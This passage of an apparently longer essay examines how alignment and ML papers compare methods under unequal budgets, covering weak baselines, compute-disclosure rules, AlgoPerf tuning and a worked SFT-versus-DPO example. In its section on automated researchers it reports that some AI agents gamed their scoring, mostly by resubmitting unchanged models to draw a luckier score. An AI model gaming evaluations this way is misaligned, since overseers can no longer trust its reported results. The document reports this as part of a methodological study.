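This makes claims about commercial products hard to check, but it matters less for most method papers. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, were the most used in research. A team that trains two copies of Llama knows what it used to train each copy after the download.

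### What authors and reviewers gain from a strong baseline

The best evidence on incentives comes from recommender systems, which predict how a user will rate a film or product. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, revisited a standard test with ten million film ratings. For five years, papers at leading conferences had reported new methods that clearly beat the old ones on this test. One older method, Bayesian matrix factorization, describes each user and each film by a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the lists match. Its published error was 0.8197, and the best new method had reached 0.7634.

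Rendle and colleagues set up the old method carefully and got an error of 0.7633, matching the best new method. Adding refinements that had been known for about a decade lowered the error to 0.7485. All the apparent progress over five years had come from comparing new methods with a badly run baseline.

The usual safeguards had not revealed that the old method was poorly set up. The dataset was public, the test procedure was simple, and many of the papers gave standard deviations. One standard deviation for the old method was only 0.0004, while careful set-up lowered the error by more than 0.05. As Rendle and colleagues point out, a significance test measures the variation within one set-up and can't detect that the set-up is poor.

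They contrast this with the Netflix Prize, a public competition that ended in 2009, in which teams tried to predict film ratings better than Netflix's own system. Entrants kept publishing better results for plain matrix factorization. Its error on the public test fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985 without any change to the basic model, slightly more than the winning score improved between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes. The methods that did best there were also the best on the other dataset ten years later.

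Rendle and colleagues think rewards explain the difference. The Netflix Prize went to the team with the lowest error, whatever its method, whereas reviewers rarely see a better result from an old method as worth publishing. Two cases can't prove this, and the competition also differed in having a hidden test set and a winning entry that combined hundreds of models. But rewards fit the evidence better than expense does, since matrix factorization takes little computing by today's standards.

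Reviewers also have reasons to let a weak baseline pass. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) speculates that they may feel they have no choice but to accept a paper with strong numbers, because conferences review each paper only once and a rejection doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix the flaw before the next submission.

Incentives can distort results even when everyone is honest. Suppose many teams each invent a method that is exactly as good as the baseline, and errors in set-up and measurement produce differences with a standard deviation of 2 points. If teams only write up leads of more than 1 point, 31% of them will publish, with an average lead of 2.3 points. Teams also look for bugs when their new method does badly but not when it does well, so they find the bugs that weaken their method and miss the ones that weaken the baseline.

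The faulty baselines in reasoning research fit this pattern. The larger of the two software bugs behind the mixed-policy results affected only the baseline, and the low starting scores that Chandak and colleagues found made the new methods look better. Critics went looking for such errors, so these examples can't show how often errors make new methods look worse. Ivison and colleagues, Gorbatovski and colleagues and several other teams have published strong baselines in alignment research, but generally as separate studies, after the original claims had spread.

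### AI agents with 150 attempts against people with one

Papers leave out researchers' effort more often than any other part of the budget, and it is becoming possible to buy that effort by the hour from AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellows program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents and people work on the same problems.

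The study covered ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, received the scores and tried again. The agents could also read each other's results. For the human baseline, 28 researchers with AI safety experience contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours per idea. The team then implemented each idea and trained models with it using three random seeds, but the researchers couldn't revise their ideas.

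The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents overtook the people after 6.4 hours on average. The budgets for a single failure can be worked out from the hourly rates and the number of attempts that Chen and colleagues report:

| For one failure | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | Up to 240 hours | Up to 34 hours on average (30 ideas on seven failures) |
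| Price per hour | About $4 | $150 |
| Cost of that time | Up to $960 | Up to about $5,100 on average |
| Methods tried | 44 to 221 | 4.3 on average |
| Revision after seeing scores | Yes | No |

The agents' roughly 150 training runs add about 75 processor-hours, which would cost around $200 at the H100 price and somewhat more on the newer H200s that the study used. The table leaves out the agents that surveyed the literature and checked the code, the computing for evaluation, and the work of building the system. It also leaves out the cost of recruiting and reviewing the human experts. Still, the agents probably cost less per failure than the human experts. Equal spending would not have helped the experts, because they lacked feedback.

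The scoring made feedback especially valuable. A method's score was the geometric mean of its gains on three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark didn't improve. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. A researcher who had seen such a result might have fixed the idea with one more run.

The agents also benefited from choosing the best of many noisy scores. If 150 methods were all equally good, the highest measured score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above their average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and some agents tried to exploit it. The researchers detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

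A second experiment in the same study is much closer to an equal-budget comparison. The team ran the agents 30 times starting from a human idea and 30 times without one, under the same rules and on the same models. Both sets of runs reached similar scores. The agents were free to abandon the human idea, but the result suggests that the rounds of testing mattered more than who had the first idea. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both worked mainly by training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. A further control, requiring little extra work, would compare the human ideas with the agents' first proposals, made before the agents had seen any scores.

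Chen and colleagues explicitly present their main result as evidence that agents can produce many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison. The data support that claim. Their abstract is less careful, because it states that the human methods did worse without mentioning that the people could not revise them.

In the same study, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples and brought its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Chen and colleagues note that this is two to three orders of magnitude less data than the published recipes for Tülu 3 and Llama 2 Chat used. But like LIMA's thousand examples, that count excludes the work of finding the data, and the agent tested more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours to find it. The agent was also optimizing for the same audit that produced the score,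 and the early version had already had some supervised training with alignment-relevant data.

### When an unequal budget is reasonable

Other people have already spent years tuning an established baseline. When DPO was new, nobody knew that it needed a very low learning rate, and a strict rule of equal trials might have led researchers to dismiss it. Netflix Prize teams needed years to tune plain matrix factorization well, so the inventors of a new method can hardly be expected to find its best settings in as few runs as an old method needs. Even Rendle and colleagues grant that the papers with weak baselines produced many useful techniques.

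This argument is weaker when the old method's recipe comes from a different model or dataset, because its years of tuning may not apply and the baseline needs exploration too. The MovieLens results were wrong for this reason, even though the old method was thoroughly understood elsewhere.

Some methods also show an advantage only at larger budgets. This was true of some of Khatri and colleagues' recipes, which a small equal-budget test would have rejected. That possibility is a good reason to keep working on a method that loses such a test, but it only weakly supports a claim that the method is better unless the authors show that its lead grows, or its deficit shrinks, as the budget rises.

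An unequal comparison can also be right for a buyer who has idle processors but no money for annotators, as long as the baseline can use those processors too.

The most practical objection is the burden on small teams. If a conference required full tuning, a paper with four baselines, the number Bouthillier and Varoquaux found to be typical, and 50 settings for each would need 200 baseline runs. At about one processor-hour per run, as in Li's study, these would take two days on four processors. With runs as long as the one in *JustRL*, they would take 65 years on the same four processors. Only a handful of companies could meet such a rule for large experiments, and those companies publish the least about their budgets.

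## What a paper should report about cost

Conferences and benchmark organizers already have some rules about cost. These rules are for machine learning in general, training algorithms, or AI agents, so each set covers only part of what a comparison of alignment methods needs.

### The NeurIPS checklist

Every paper submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS must include a checklist, and the organizers can reject papers without one before review. Under the compute item in the NeurIPS (2026) checklist, authors should give the processor type, the memory and the compute for each run, and estimate the total. They should also disclose whether the whole project took more compute than the reported experiments, for example because of preliminary or failed runs. Other items cover how the authors chose hyperparameters, what variation their error bars capture and what they paid crowdworkers.

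An author can answer yes to every item and still publish an unfair comparison, because no item covers whether the baseline had as many tuning runs as the new method. The item on pay covers only people, not labels bought from a model. Authors can also answer no if they give a good reason, such as error bars requiring too much compute, and doing so is generally not grounds for rejection.

Researchers can easily overlook the question of whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments. *To Align or Not To Align* (October 2026) answers yes to the compute item. Its justification includes the processor type, memory, running times and an approximate total for the reported experiments, but not whether the project used more.

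Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a much fuller account in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. Their reported reinforcement learning runs took about 2,950 processor-hours, which they divide among seven groups of experiments. Scoring, sampling and reward model training took less than 100 more. The whole project, including preliminary, failed and discarded runs, took about 3,450, so the first figure alone would understate the project's compute by about a seventh. Even a whole-project total would not be enough for a comparison of methods, because all the discarded runs might have been used to develop the new method.

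Some evidence suggests that such rules work. Hao and colleagues found that conferences that enforce compute disclosure tend to have higher reporting rates. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* reports that the share of papers giving both the model and the number of processors rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025 at three language-processing conferences. Neither study isolates the effect of a checklist. Conferences differ in many other ways, and authors may have started to report more because compute became more important to their work.

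### Tuning rules in AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf is a benchmark for training algorithms, the procedures that update a network's weights. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first AlgoPerf competition. Each entry trained networks on eight tasks, including translation and speech recognition, and scored well if it reached the target accuracy quickly on identical hardware.

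Entrants could choose between two sets of tuning rules. Under external tuning, they specified one range of settings for all tasks. The organizers drew five settings from it, ran each one and kept the fastest result. They repeated this five times with new random seeds and used the median. Under self-tuning, any time the algorithm spent looking for good settings counted as training time, but entrants had three times as long to reach the target.

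The MLCommons consortium lists its benchmark results under both external-tuning and self-tuning rules in *Benchmark Suite Results*. A baseline with the same tuning budget was hard to beat. Only five of the ten external-tuning entries scored higher than the baseline, and only one of the five self-tuning entries did. The self-tuning winner would have come eighth under the external-tuning rules, behind the baseline there, so an algorithm's ranking depends partly on the tuning rules.

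Alignment papers could easily adopt the rule of five trials from a range declared in advance. The time-to-target score would be harder to use, because researchers would first have to agree on a target for qualities such as helpfulness.

### Cost-controlled tests of agents

An AI agent calls a language model repeatedly, for instance to write a program, test it and correct the errors. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) compared three such agents with a simple baseline on 164 short programming problems. If a program failed the example tests, the baseline called the same model again, up to five times, with slightly more random sampling each time. This is close to best-of-n, with the tests used to pick the program.

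The best agent was not significantly more accurate than the baseline. Two of the agents cost over 50% more to run, and the third cost over 50 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no agent paper that had tried this baseline on these problems, so researchers had credited planning and reflection with gains that simple retries could produce. They acknowledge that more elaborate methods may still help on harder problems.

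They recommend controlling compute when the goal is to find out which idea works, because prices change and large companies may pay less. Buyers should compare prices instead. They also recommend publishing token counts with dollar costs, so that anyone can recalculate the costs later.

Much of the same team put this into practice in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard that ran nine models on nine benchmarks and recorded the cost of every run. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or an average of $1.84 each. On a test of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30% at about five times the cost. The leaderboard shows accuracy against both tokens and dollars. The two comparisons can differ greatly because token prices vary between models. In September 2025, an output token from Claude Opus 4.1 cost almost 190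 times as much as one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for testing changes to coding agents, also reports a score and a model cost for every completed evaluation.

### Eight items for alignment papers

These rules leave two large gaps for alignment research: the cost of labels and how tuning is divided between methods. Reporting the eight items below would fill these gaps, and each item would have exposed a weakness in at least one published comparison.

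1. A cost table with a column for every method. It should list labels, training, sampling, tuning and the compute for each answer, in physical units as well as money. It should also include the work of making the data. LIMA's thousand examples look cheap only because the count omits the hours of curation. The cost per answer should match how people will use the system. One benchmark asks a model all its questions about a novel at once, and there, looking up relevant passages costs half as much as having the model read the whole book. When questions come one at a time, looking up passages costs less than a twentieth as much, as Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024.

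2. The name of the resource held equal, with figures for the others. "At equal label spending" is clear, while "at matched budget" is not. Bhat's use of the second phrase, for example, covered baselines that were each matched on something different.

3. Simple baselines, where they apply: SFT on the same spending, best-of-n with the same reward model, and RFT on the same samples. Sharma and colleagues needed only SFT on answers from the stronger model to explain most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback. For DPO, the RFT baseline can be very cheap, because the team can run SFT on the preferred answer in each pair without sampling anything new.

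4. The number of settings tried for each method, the range they came from and how the team chose among them. If the settings come from a published recipe, the paper should name it. This item would have drawn attention to the low learning rate of SRFT's SFT baseline. If the team publishes the score of every trial, readers can also calculate the expected best score for equal numbers of trials.

5. Results at several budgets. In Banerjee and colleagues' summarization test, human preference pairs harmed one model at a small budget and helped it at a large one. Even three budgets show whether a lead is growing or shrinking. They don't require extra labels, because the smaller datasets can be subsets of the largest.

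6. A recalculation under other prices. Bhatnagar did this for image models by recalculating the break-even point with a cheaper training method. Dollar prices also reveal when a convenient substitute for cost is misleading. In 2024, the company Mistral published a chart that used active parameters to represent cost. On that measure, its Mixtral 8x7B model cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for it.

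7. Several seeds, confidence intervals and a primary test fixed before training. Chaudhry decided in advance that a difference would count only if it exceeded twice the standard deviation between seeds and had the same sign on a harder test. Training on mixed instead of easy prompts raised RFT's score by 3.7 points, which met this standard. GRPO gained 4.4 points, which did not, because its scores varied more between seeds. Without the rule, a reader might have concluded that GRPO benefited more. The single-seed comparisons on 30 competition questions that Hochlehnert and colleagues criticized would also have failed such a test.

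8. A baseline reproduced in a second codebase or against a published score. This would have revealed the software bugs that weakened the SFT baseline in studies of mixed training. Before the main test, Bhatnagar checked that the three main models matched their published scores to within 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A plan fixed in advance can still use too few prompts. Bhatnagar's original plan had people judge only 80, and the resulting interval ran from 8.8 points in favour of the trained model to 6.3 points in favour of best-of-16. That was too wide to detect the 5.5-point gap that people later found on all 398 prompts. A paper should also report the smallest difference its test could reliably detect.

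Reproducing a published baseline has a similar weakness, because the published score may be wrong. For example, a team that reproduced the old film-rating method's published prediction error would have confirmed a weak baseline. A second codebase is a better check if it doesn't share the faulty component. Several popular training programs can use DeepSpeed, so its bug could have produced the same wrong score in all of them.

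### A filled-in example

Suppose a team has a base model with 8 billion parameters and $5,000 for human labels. It can spend everything on demonstrations for SFT, or buy fewer demonstrations and spend the rest on preference labels for DPO. The scores, label counts and label prices in this example are invented. The compute costs are rough estimates based on the operation counts and prices given earlier, assuming 500-token answers.

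| Invented example | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations at $1.00 | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| Preference labels at $0.50 | None | 7,500 |
| Cost of labels | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Sampling the answers to compare | None | $4 |
| Operations in the final run | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 5.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cost of the final run | $0.60 | $2.40 |
| Settings tried | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of the other nine runs | $5 | $22 |
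| Average length of an answer in use | 500 tokens | 600 tokens |
| Total before use | $5,006 | $5,028 |

Before training, the team fixed its primary test as the difference in win rate against reference answers at equal label spending. The team uses 2,000 new prompts and three seeds. DPO wins 58% and SFT 54%, with a 95% interval of 2 to 6 points for the difference. SFT on the same 1,250 demonstrations and then on the preferred answers from DPO's pairs reaches 55%. Best-of-4 from the model trained on those demonstrations, with a reward model trained on the same pairs, reaches 57%. A second training program reproduces the SFT score to within half a point.

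The team then trains DPO on smaller subsets of its pairs, which gives two more comparisons with the same SFT model:

| Held equal (invented results) | Data for SFT | Data for SFT, then DPO | SFT | DPO | Difference, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label spending, $5,000 | 5,000 demonstrations | 1,250 demonstrations, 7,500 pairs | 54% | 58% | DPO leads by 2 to 6 points |
| Labelled items, 5,000 | 5,000 demonstrations | 1,250 demonstrations, 3,750 pairs | 54% | 55% | From 1 point behind to 3 ahead |
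| Training operations, 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 5,000 demonstrations | 1,250 demonstrations, 1,400 pairs | 54% | 51% | SFT leads by 1 to 5 points |

DPO performs better when label spending is equal, SFT performs better when training compute is equal, and the comparison with equal numbers of labelled items is inconclusive. All three results are correct, so a paper that reported only that the budgets were equal could support whichever conclusion its authors preferred. A team that has to buy human labels should choose DPO, since the compute costs differ by only a few dollars. SFT is the better choice for a team that already has both kinds of data but very little compute.

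The team can also use the comparison with 5,000 items to report the result at a different price, without another run. If a preference label cost as much as a demonstration, $5,000 would buy exactly 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 pairs, and DPO's lead would shrink from four points to one.

With AI labels, equal label spending would no longer mean roughly equal total spending. At the GPT-4o prices given earlier, the labels for each method would cost $11 to $12. Sampling, training and tuning would raise the total to about $17 for SFT and $39 for DPO. The team would then need to compare the methods at equal total cost, and would need new training runs because AI labels might produce different scores.

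None of the three comparisons isolates the effect of DPO's loss, because the two methods learn from different data. The comparison with SFT on the preferred answers comes closest. Both models start from the same 1,250 demonstrations and use the same 7,500 pairs, so the three-point difference comes from how DPO uses the pairs, including the dispreferred answers. Part of that difference might reflect a judge's preference for longer answers, which is one reason to report answer length. Another is that the extra 100 tokens would add roughly $60 to the cost of every million answers.

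### The burden on small groups

Comparing two ways to spend $5,000 costs more than $5,000, because the team has to buy the data for both. In the example, the two methods share 1,250 demonstrations, but the team still needs 5,000 demonstrations and 7,500 preference labels, which cost $8,750 in total. A team that uses public datasets avoids this expense. The additional training is cheap by comparison, since 60 more runs at no more than $2.40 each would cost less than $150.

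Long reinforcement learning runs are far more expensive. At the H100 price given earlier, comparing two methods with three seeds each, in runs as long as the one in *JustRL*, would cost about $189,000 before any tuning. Many groups have far fewer resources. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* reports that, among language-processing papers from 2025 that gave both the model and the number of processors, 35.9% used only one or two. Central testing would not necessarily be cheaper. Kasimbeg and colleagues needed about 49,240 hours on eight-processor machines to score the AlgoPerf entries, which would take more than 11 years on four processors of the same kind.

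A conference therefore can't reasonably demand all eight items from everyone. But the cost table, the named resource, the number of settings and the recalculation under other prices require only good records. Reviewers could expect these four from every paper and ask for more runs only when the authors claim that their method is better, not just promising.

NeurIPS already has categories that could support this distinction. Its main track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) lets authors submit high-risk ideas with preliminary results as "Concept & Feasibility" papers. The "Negative Results" category would suit a finding that a method's lead disappears when budgets are matched. The organizers expect the bar for both to be high.

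### Loopholes and trade secrets

Authors could formally meet the standard and still favour their own method, most simply by trying several definitions of an equal budget and reporting the one that gives the best result. Fixing the primary test in advance prevents this only if others can check when it was fixed. Bhatnagar's plan, for example, was a time-stamped file in a private repository. A public registry entry would be stronger evidence, and authors worried about competitors could keep it sealed until publication.

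A team can also explore hundreds of settings informally, declare a narrow range around the best ones and then report five trials. AlgoPerf partly guards against this by also testing entries on variants of the tasks that the entrants haven't seen. An entry that is too slow on a variant loses its score for the original task. Under the external-tuning rules, five of the eleven results on one task didn't count for this reason, including the baseline's. An alignment paper could similarly apply its chosen settings to a second dataset without further tuning.

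Readers can also check the trials a paper reports against the whole project's compute, if authors break that total down by method. If a paper lists five trials of two hours each but the project used 500 hours on the same method, readers can ask what the other 490 were for. Authors can still misreport the figures, so they should publish the logs of their runs where possible. A log of decisions also helps. In their study of reward model edits, Wang and colleagues list four changes they made after writing their plan. One was to cancel a set of runs, before looking at any results, because the two conditions had different reward spreads.

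Companies have an additional reason to withhold their training compute and label prices, which can reveal their strategy. They could publish ratios instead. If a company reports that the new method used 1.4 times the baseline's compute and the same labels, readers learn much of what they need to judge the comparison, but not the size of either run. For human labels, a company could give the number of labels and the hours they took, and readers could estimate the cost using a wage they consider reasonable. Outsiders can't verify such figures, so a claim that rests on them deserves less confidence than one with public models and data. Still, an unverified ratio is more useful than no information about the baseline's budget.

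### A version for low budgets

A group with a few processors can still make a useful comparison by using a small model and public labels. The comparison needs the new method, the established method and one simple baseline, such as SFT on the preferred answers. The group tries five settings for each method, chosen from a range written down before training. It picks each method's best setting on one set of questions, trains with that setting on two more seeds, and reports the scores from all three seeds on a different set of questions.

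This comes to 21 runs. If each takes about one processor-hour, as in Li's comparison of post-training algorithms, they would take a little over five hours on four processors and cost about $58 at the H100 price. Running each of the three chosen settings once on a quarter of the data would take less than one additional processor-hour and give a first indication of whether the lead depends on the budget.

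The paper then needs only a short table and a sentence naming the resource held equal. For each method, the table should give the number and source of the labels, the processor-hours for the final run and for everything else, the number of settings, and the average length of an answer. If evaluation is the expensive part, as it often is for agents, researchers can use fewer test tasks. *DeltaSelect* uses repeated trials from an existing benchmark to choose a fixed set of informative tasks that fits the budget. A smaller test can detect only larger differences, so researchers should treat a small lead as inconclusive.
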